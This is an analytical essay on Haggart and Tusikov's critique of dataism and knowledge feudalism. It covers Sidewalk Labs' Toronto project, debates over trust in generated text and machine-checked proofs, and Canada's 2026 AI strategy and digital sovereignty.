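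### Dataism and the new experts

The argument about legitimacy applies no matter who owns the data or the computers. Haggart and Tusikov consider the power to decide what counts as knowledge more important than the power to regulate access to it. In Europe, the Church once held most of the power to decide what counts as knowledge, and much of it passed to science during the Enlightenment. Haggart and Tusikov think dataism is now challenging science.

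A dataist assumes that people can measure human behaviour accurately, and that anyone with enough data and computing power can understand the world by finding correlations. The journalist Chris Anderson took this furthest in 2008 when he announced the "end of theory". If correlations are enough, nobody needs a theory of what drives suicide rates or of how states deal with one another. Haggart and Tusikov reject this for the same reason they reject the idea of raw data. They add that if all data is alike, people who can collect and process it seem qualified to work on any subject, and those who have studied one subject for decades lose standing. They call this "a technician's authority".

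Their main example is Toronto's waterfront. In 2017 the public agency in charge of the land chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a new district. The company later estimated that its plans would cost C$39 billion, but the only completed project it could point to was a set of advertising kiosks in New York that provided Wi-Fi. Verily, another sister company, is a similar example from the pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump announced that Google was building a national website for Covid-19 screening, but Verily had only begun a small pilot in the San Francisco area. By the end of the year its tool had contributed to less than 1 percent of American tests.

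In both cases, officials trusted a technology company outside its field. But Haggart and Tusikov chose failures, and outsiders with data sometimes succeed. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that biologists had worked out over decades and placed in a public database. It earned its authority in biology by passing a test that biologists had set, a blind contest that compared AlphaFold's predictions with results the organisers had kept secret.

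Another part of their argument would hold even if every prediction were accurate, because a city can't decide from traffic data alone whether it should favour buses or cars. Sidewalk Labs treated Toronto's transport trouble as poor coordination among ride-hailing cars, deliveries and other traffic, which a data company could fix. It could instead have treated it as a lack of money for crumbling infrastructure. The writer Evgeny Morozov uses the term "technological solutionism" for treating a political disagreement as an engineering problem with a correct answer.

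### Why Haggart distrusts generated text

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and universities and publishers soon began to restrict it. Haggart (2023) defended the restrictions in *Blayne Haggart discusses concerns about new ChatGPT chatbot*, an essay also published in Academic Matters. He first argues that people believe reporters and scholars because they work in a way that others can inspect. They collect evidence by a known method and can name sources that a reader can look up.

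In *ChatGPT Strikes at the Heart of the Scientific World View*, Haggart argues that ChatGPT produces whatever words are most likely to follow the words before them. A sentence it generates may be true, but it appears only because it was likely, so it is not based on a source. Scholars who publish such text under their own names are asking readers to believe it because a scholar signed it. Haggart calls this an argument from authority, which scientific method was meant to replace. He connects this with dataism, since a language model works from correlations and has no scientific theory or method.

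Tusikov and Haggart stated this conclusion most strongly in the Canadian magazine Policy Options in November 2025. They wrote of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images: "By design, its outputs can never be trusted." In April 2026, they wrote in the same magazine that the output can never be "fully trusted". They reason that a chatbot's false statement is not a malfunction, because the program is doing what its makers built it to do, and so nobody can fix the problem.

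The later wording is much easier to defend, but it also applies to newspapers and doctors. Haggart grants in his essay that reporters keep their authority despite making mistakes. His case therefore depends more on how the text was produced than on how many errors it contains.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that the believer must be able to give reasons for it, while externalists hold that a reliable process behind the belief can be enough. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, combines the two views and studies how justification is spread across groups of people. Haggart asks for reasons and sources, as an internalist would. But most readers never look up a newspaper's sources and rely on its record, so they are externalists in practice. By the externalist standard, a chatbot with a good enough record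 would deserve some trust.

Researchers can measure such a record. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, and its collaborators put more than 22,000 artificially generated questions about public services to leading AI models and compared the replies with official answers from the government's website. Afterward, the institute doubted whether chatbots can reliably inform citizens, which supports Tusikov and Haggart's caution. But the institute treats trust as something to test task by task, which Tusikov and Haggart's 2025 statement rules out in advance.

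The technology has also changed since Haggart wrote the essay. Many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources, so readers can often check them, although the linked page sometimes doesn't support what the chatbot wrote. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers to math and programming problems, so Haggart's description of them as "complex autocomplete machines" doesn't capture well what they can do.

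His complaint that they "repackage others' work" has held up better. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make a friendlier version of the same point in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare large models to writing, print and internet search, which let people use what others have learned, and they reject the view that models are intelligent agents. If they are right, generated text has human sources but usually doesn't name them, so the credit, and the authority that comes with it, can go to the company that runs the model.

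### Proofs that a computer can check

A result from November 2026 is hard to reconcile with Haggart's essay. OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a well-known open problem about polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The conjecture held that any two corners of a polyhedron are connected by a fairly short path of edges, with the number of edges growing no faster than some polynomial, such as a square or a cube, in the number of faces and dimensions. The question matters in optimisation because the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, moves along these edges.

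The mathematician Sophie Huiberts described the result, which passed the proof checker Lean, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). A proof in Lean is a file in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A small program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the file if any fails, regardless of whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

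Haggart thinks a text's authority comes mainly from how people produced it, and he treats the text itself as secondary. But with a formal proof the text matters more, because anyone with a copy of the file can run the check without trusting OpenAI or knowing how its model arrived at the idea. The disproof also can't be repackaged work in any simple sense, since no one had settled the question before.

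Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a mathematician must still confirm that the statement is the Hirsch conjecture, with every definition right. That is far less work than checking the whole proof, though only someone who knows the subject can do it.

Few other outputs can be checked so completely. Programmers can test generated software, but only for the cases someone thought of. A laboratory can make and test a molecule that a model proposed, but this takes time and money. A reader can compare a factual claim with a reliable source if there is one. No program can verify that a summary kept what mattered in a long file, or that a decision about a person was fair.

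In Policy Options, Tusikov and Haggart doubt that putting a human in charge of the final decision is enough protection against AI errors. They describe how Canada's immigration department rejected an application for permanent residence after a generative AI tool had produced false job duties for the applicant. An official who compared the output with the applicant's documents would presumably have noticed the error. But Tusikov and Haggart argue that people tend to defer to computers, especially when they have too many files and too little time. They also fear that people who rely on these tools lose the skill needed to catch the errors.

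This argument is stronger than the one about design because it depends on how offices work and would apply even to a fairly accurate program. It also bears on what happens to experts. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately". The model's confidence is irrelevant for a Lean proof, but elsewhere a user needs enough knowledge to tell a sound answer from a plausible one. The essay concludes that genuine expertise will become more valuable. That may be so, but an employer who needs experts can still dismiss them, particularly if the employer believes the software has replaced them.

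Part of Haggart's view of science also still holds for computer-checked proofs. He values theory as well as verification, and a proof can be correct without showing much about why the result is true. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), warn of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They also worry that researchers will drift towards the questions AI tools handle well. Mathematicians can study a machine's proof for its ideas, as they do with difficult human proofs, but they have to choose to spend time on it.

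AI's success in mathematics could even strengthen dataism if people take it as evidence that AI can do unrelated work. A correct proof about polyhedra is no evidence that an AI system can run a benefits office, just as a good search engine was no evidence that Google's sister company could build a neighbourhood. Tusikov and Haggart's November 2025 article in Policy Options contains some evidence that many people don't make this inference. In a Leger poll that August, 64 percent of respondents said they might trust AI with simple household tasks, but only 36 percent would trust it for health advice and 31 percent for legal help. What people do at work may differ from what they tell a pollster, but these answers don't suggest a general faith in data.

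## Three policy strategies and the Canadian case

Haggart and Tusikov think any government now has to answer two questions about valuable knowledge: who should control it, and what should limit that control. For example, if sensors on a city street record people's movements, control of the readings could go to the company that installed the sensors, the city, or the people recorded. Somebody must also decide whether whoever controls the readings may sell them to an insurer or pass them to the police.

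Haggart and Tusikov don't assume that wider access to knowledge is always better, since few people want nuclear secrets to circulate freely. Of the three broad strategies they describe, knowledge feudalism and digital economic nationalism are competing ways to gain control, while decommodification is meant to set limits.

### Control across open borders

For most of the twentieth century, the main dispute in trade policy was between free trade and protection. Economists defend free trade with the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that countries can all gain if each specialises in what it produces relatively well and trades for the rest. That theory fits goods better than knowledge, which can cross a border without changing owners, as Nike's shoe designs do. Haggart and Tusikov therefore care less about whether borders are open than about who controls the knowledge after it crosses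 them.

This changes what a country can expect from foreign investment. The branch plants of American carmakers gave Canada much of its manufacturing industry. Haggart and Tusikov argue that a technology company's branch office does less for its host country, because it employs fewer people and the patents, data and profits go back to head office. But they underrate how much the host country gains from staff who leave. Two of the three founders of Cohere, a Toronto AI company that the Canadian government has backed, had worked for Google's AI research group.

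### The leader and its challengers

Knowledge feudalism is the strategy of those who already hold valuable knowledge. It combines strong IP rights and control over data with free flows across borders, so a company can collect royalties and data everywhere while keeping control at home. The name comes from "information feudalism", a term the regulation scholar Peter Drahos coined in the 1990s and developed with John Braithwaite in a 2002 book. They used it to mean "a transfer of knowledge assets from the intellectual commons into private hands" through IP rights. Haggart and Tusikov extend the idea to data and technical standards.

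The United States is their main example. It spread strong IP rules through TRIPS, and its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada restricts data localisation rules, which require companies to keep data in the country where they collected it. In 2021 a senior American trade official put fighting data localisation "in any form" first among his priorities. However, American policy has not always fit the label. In October 2023 the United States dropped its demand for free data flows in WTO talks, partly to leave room for regulating its own technology companies.

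Evgeny Morozov objected to this kind of feudal language in a 2022 essay on "techno-feudalism". He argued that companies such as Google invest heavily and compete for profit as other capitalists do, and that capitalists have always used political power and seizure alongside the market. In a footnote citing the essay, Haggart and Tusikov write that they use feudalism as a metaphor for private monopoly power and do not claim a return to medieval times. That reply is good enough because they agree with Morozov on the substance, and elsewhere in the book they call turning data into a commodity "pretty much business-as-usual" for market societies. The metaphor can still mislead by suggesting that the leading technology companies are as secure as lords, when they spend enormous sums because they feel insecure.

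Countries that lack such knowledge tend towards digital economic nationalism, in which the state leads efforts to create valuable knowledge and keep it under domestic control. Governments favour promising companies, buy from them and encourage them to share data and patents with one another but not with foreigners. Canada's "superclusters" programme, launched in 2018, directed federal money to groups of companies in chosen industries. Estonia keeps sensitive state data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, on servers under Estonian jurisdiction. Haggart and Tusikov regard China and the European Union as the leading practitioners of this strategy, and they reject the idea that it is inherently authoritarian.

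Haggart and Tusikov object that nationalists want to take over the existing system without changing it. Companies and governments still collect as much data as they can, and a localisation rule may even help a government spy on its own citizens by keeping their records within reach. A successful challenger may also start dictating rules to others. Haggart and Tusikov see this in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has governed how companies anywhere handle the personal data of people in the EU. According to a 2021 United Nations count, 67 of 120 countries outside the EU had adopted a similar law. At a conference in Germany, Haggart and Tusikov dismayed their hosts by calling this a type of neocolonialism, because countries that had no say in writing the rules adopt them to keep access to the European market.

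The objection about consent is fair, but they go further and describe the EU as an aspiring knowledge feudalist. The GDPR restricts what companies may do with data and earns the EU no royalties. If any government that sets rules for other countries is feudalist, the term means little more than structural power.

### Taking knowledge off the market

Decommodification means limiting the treatment of knowledge as a product for sale. Haggart and Tusikov compare it to labour law, which sets minimum wages and maximum working hours without abolishing labour markets. They would shorten and narrow IP protection, and adopt new IP laws only on evidence that those laws improve the spread and use of knowledge. They also want mandatory licensing of clean technology patents, so that others can use them without the owners' consent. A small country could not do all of this alone, because TRIPS sets minimum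 terms of protection.

Their central rule for data is that a holder may use it only for the purpose it was gathered for. Amazon could use a voice recording from a smart speaker to answer the user's question, but not to sell advertising or guess at the user's character. They would also restrict or ban commercial profiling based on faces and voices, regulate data brokers strictly and let people opt out of data markets. Governments would not use automated systems to decide who qualifies for social services, or in immigration and criminal justice cases where the result could seriously affect someone's life.

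European law already contains a version of the central rule. Under the GDPR, companies must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. But people can consent to new uses by clicking "I agree", and the law covers only data about identifiable people. Haggart and Tusikov conclude that individual rights need collective ones beside them:

- **Group privacy** would protect people whom an analyst sorts into a category, such as those prone to a disease, even if the analyst never names anyone. Its supporters have yet to settle who counts as a member, and people may not know that they belong to such a group.
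- **Data justice**, as the legal scholar Linnet Taylor defines it, includes fair representation in data, protection from discrimination and the freedom to stay out of data markets.
- **Indigenous data sovereignty** gives Indigenous peoples authority over data about their communities, lands and culture. It can conflict with campaigns for open government data, because a community may want to keep some knowledge to itself.
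- **Data cooperatives** let members pool their data and decide who may use it. Salus Coop in Barcelona does this with health data for research.
- **Data trusts** put an independent steward between the people who supply data and the organisations that use it.

Haggart and Tusikov are wary of data trusts. They quote Sean McDonald, a specialist in data governance, who wrote that trusts "manage assets, but do not inherently solve capitalism's asymmetries". The word "trust" can also win public confidence for a plan that its promoters have barely explained.

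The hardest problem for the central rule is that people often discover valuable uses for data after collecting it. Doctors keep records to treat patients, for example, and researchers can use them years later to find a drug's side effects. A strict rule would forbid this and a loose one would permit almost anything, so much depends on who may approve a new purpose. A cooperative can give that approval for members who have chosen to join, but not easily for everyone who walks past a traffic sensor.

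### What Sidewalk Labs proposed in Toronto

In October 2017, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs won the right to plan Quayside, a Toronto district covering 12 acres of underused industrial land. It wanted to make Quayside a smart city, a district whose services run on data from networks of sensors. It also wanted self-driving cars, heated pavements and robots that carried rubbish through tunnels. When Haggart and Tusikov watched the first public meeting online, they heard a lot about such devices and little about who would control the data and IP.

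The company's plan became public in June 2019. By October, Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the land, had negotiated large changes, which it listed in its *Overview of Realignment of MIDP Threshold Issue Resolution*.

| Issue | Sidewalk Labs' plan, June 2019 | Terms agreed, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 190 acres | 12 acres |
| Oversight of data | A new "Urban Data Trust" | Waterfront Toronto in charge, with no new trust |
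| Location of data | "Best efforts" to keep it in Canada | Personal data in Canada; "commercially reasonable efforts" for the rest |
| Patents on digital inventions | No enforcement of patents issued in Canada | Canadian innovators free to use the company's patents worldwide |
| Public share | 10 percent of profits from technology tested there, for 10 years | A share of global net revenue from products piloted there |

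Under Sidewalk Labs' original patent pledge, a Toronto start-up could have used the company's inventions in Canada but risked a lawsuit if it sold its product in the United States. A share of profits is also worth less than it appears. Profits are easier to hide than revenue because a company with valuable IP can move them to a low-tax country by charging its own subsidiaries licence fees.

Sidewalk Labs withdrew on 7 May 2020. Its chief executive, Daniel Doctoroff, blamed the "unprecedented economic uncertainty" of the pandemic. Haggart and Tusikov also point to changing priorities within Google and Sidewalk Labs' failure to secure land beyond the 12 acres. Local activists, organised as #BlockSidewalk, slowed the approval process and drew attention to the plan's flaws, but Haggart and Tusikov don't claim that the activists alone ended the project.

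A purely feudalist arrangement would have left Sidewalk Labs with the data and patents, free to move both abroad, while Toronto supplied the land and the residents. The October terms moved substantially towards digital economic nationalism by providing for data storage in Canada, patent access for Canadian companies and public revenue. Decommodification would have had to start before the agency chose a company. Residents would have decided which problems needed solving, and public rules would have limited the use of any data to solving them.

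Haggart and Tusikov drew a similar lesson within days of the withdrawal in their Conversation article *Sidewalk Labs' smart city plans for Toronto are dead*: "Don't make policy with a vendor." Waterfront Toronto had invited companies to help set policy on data and IP before it had a policy of its own. Ontario's auditor general had found in 2018 that neither the agency nor the province had the necessary expertise.

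They prefer Barcelona's approach. The city collected sensor data under collective oversight and used open-source software to avoid depending on one supplier. They report that residents accepted the sensors because the purpose was clear. Barcelona's example shows that a city can set such rules, but not that the rules improved its services.

### From the 30-day sprint to "AI for All"

In autumn 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave a committee of 28 AI leaders one month to gather ideas for a new national strategy, and invited the public to contribute. In Policy Options that November, Tusikov and Haggart argued that a "30-day national sprint" could not produce sound ideas in the public interest. They also thought the Canadian government was mistaking a lasting break with the United States for a trade dispute. In their view the United States was becoming authoritarian, and American technology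 companies would do what their government wanted.

Their main example was a C$240 million deal with Cohere, which they describe as a summer 2025 agreement to improve the work of the public service. This description conflates two arrangements. Ottawa announced the money in December 2024 to help Cohere pay for computing capacity, and signed an agreement with the company on AI in the public service in August 2025.

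Tusikov and Haggart objected that Canadian money supports an American supplier, because Cohere's computing partner is CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that runs the data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. They also objected that the public service agreement gives Cohere a conflict of interest, because Cohere sells AI and helps to identify where the government should use it. They expected the government to use such tools to replace some of the 40,000 public servants whose positions it planned to cut. They wanted a proper review and a government that acted as a regulator.

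Prime Minister Mark Carney announced *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), subtitled "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. In it, the Government of Canada accepts part of this diagnosis, calling Canada "over-exposed to foreign economic and political powers" and acknowledging its reliance on foreign cloud providers and chip factories. The government's remedies are mostly those of digital economic nationalism: a supercomputer by 2031, capital for Canadian AI companies and government contracts to help those companies grow. The strategy includes more than C$2 billion in spending, some of it already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026).

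On regulation, the government promises modern privacy and online safety laws. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the strategy helps fill the gap left by a comprehensive AI bill that failed under the previous government. But companies don't have to obey a strategy, so whether Tusikov and Haggart get the regulator they demand depends on the laws that follow.

The government's priorities also differ from Haggart and Tusikov's. It wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and it values public trust largely because "Trust makes adoption possible". It cites a survey in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and treats this low trust as a problem to overcome. Haggart and Tusikov would first want to know whether the distrust is justified. The government also lists "rich data assets" in health and agriculture among Canada's advantages,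 which treats data as a commodity in the way they criticise.

### What sovereignty would cost

In January 2026, after Microsoft promised to invest more than C$7.5 billion in Canada over two years and to defend the country's digital sovereignty, Haggart argued in *Blayne Haggart discusses Canada’s digital sovereignty* (2026) that the company could not keep the second promise. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the United States claims authority over data that American companies hold, even abroad. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate committee in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would be kept from the American government, though he said such a transfer had never happened. Microsoft has offered to challenge demands for Canadian data where it has legal grounds, but Haggart points out that this leaves the decision to the company and American courts. He also fears that Washington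 could cut off Canadians' access to American software.

The Government of Canada's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) defines the term as the country staying in control "instead of relying on foreign companies, foreign systems or foreign laws". The CoreWeave data centre does not meet this definition. In the June strategy, ministers set the easier goal of "a meaningful degree of sovereign control". Trade law may also limit what they can do. The Canadian bank RBC (2025) points out that the country's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico bars governments from requiring local computing facilities and lacks the public-policy exception found in a comparable Pacific agreement.

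Lawrence Zhang, who heads Canadian policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, thinks pursuing digital sovereignty is a poor use of money. Zhang (2026), in *Productivity, not flag waving, should drive Canada’s digital strategy*, called it a "costly and likely fruitless attempt" to rebuild what Canada can already buy. He would rather help Canadian companies use the best technology available, wherever it comes from. Canadian government figures support his concern. Only about 8 percent of small and medium-sized Canadian businesses have adopted AI, compared with 26 percent in Germany.

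Haggart worries about a cut-off, a rare but serious event that ordinary productivity figures would not capture. Domestic capacity is partly insurance against this, so its value depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do. Neither Haggart nor Zhang quantifies the likelihood or the damage.

They are closer on what sovereignty means. Zhang (2026), in *From Sovereignty to Control*, argued that control matters more than domestic ownership or the location of servers, and Haggart also wants the debate to start from control. Zhang thinks contracts and encryption can provide much of it. If a Canadian hospital alone holds the keys to its encrypted files, an American cloud company cannot hand over readable data. Encryption works well for stored files but less well for AI services, which usually have to read data to process it. Encryption also doesn't stop a supplier from switching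 off the service.

The answer to a switch-off is an exit plan, a tested way to move a hospital or payment system to another supplier quickly. Open-source software helps, because users can keep running their copies whatever the original developer does. Guillaume Beaumier and Hubert Cadieux went further in May 2026, arguing in Policy Options' *Big Tech* section that Canada needs its own computing power. Limiting that effort to critical sectors would cost much less than replacing American suppliers everywhere.

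Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, shares the concern about lost control but wrote that the focus on infrastructure spending was "misplaced" and unlikely to protect Canada's autonomy (Geist 2025). The sums involved support his view, since Microsoft alone promised over three times the strategy's C$2.3 billion in two years. Lowey (2026), in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*, reports that experts at a webinar run by Zhang's centre considered the strategy's funding too little to make much difference to domestic infrastructure.

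Even if the money were enough, national control could replace an American monopolist with a Canadian one, as Haggart and Tusikov's criticism of digital economic nationalism implies. A government that funds a company, buys from it and needs it to succeed has reasons to regulate it gently. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario, where Cohere has its headquarters.

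A Canadian monopolist, unlike a foreign one, would be within reach of Canadian courts and legislators. That reduces the danger of foreign coercion, but it doesn't prevent high prices or the misuse of data. British Columbia's refusal to share detailed Covid-19 data with Indigenous leaders, for example, was an entirely domestic decision.

Canada is unlikely to produce the next Google, so the more realistic danger is that a public service won't be able to replace its supplier. Ottawa could reduce that risk through contracts that require standard formats so a competitor can take over, forbid suppliers to reuse government data for other products, and let the government inspect suppliers' systems. It could apply these terms to Cohere as well as Microsoft, without waiting for a supercomputer to be built.
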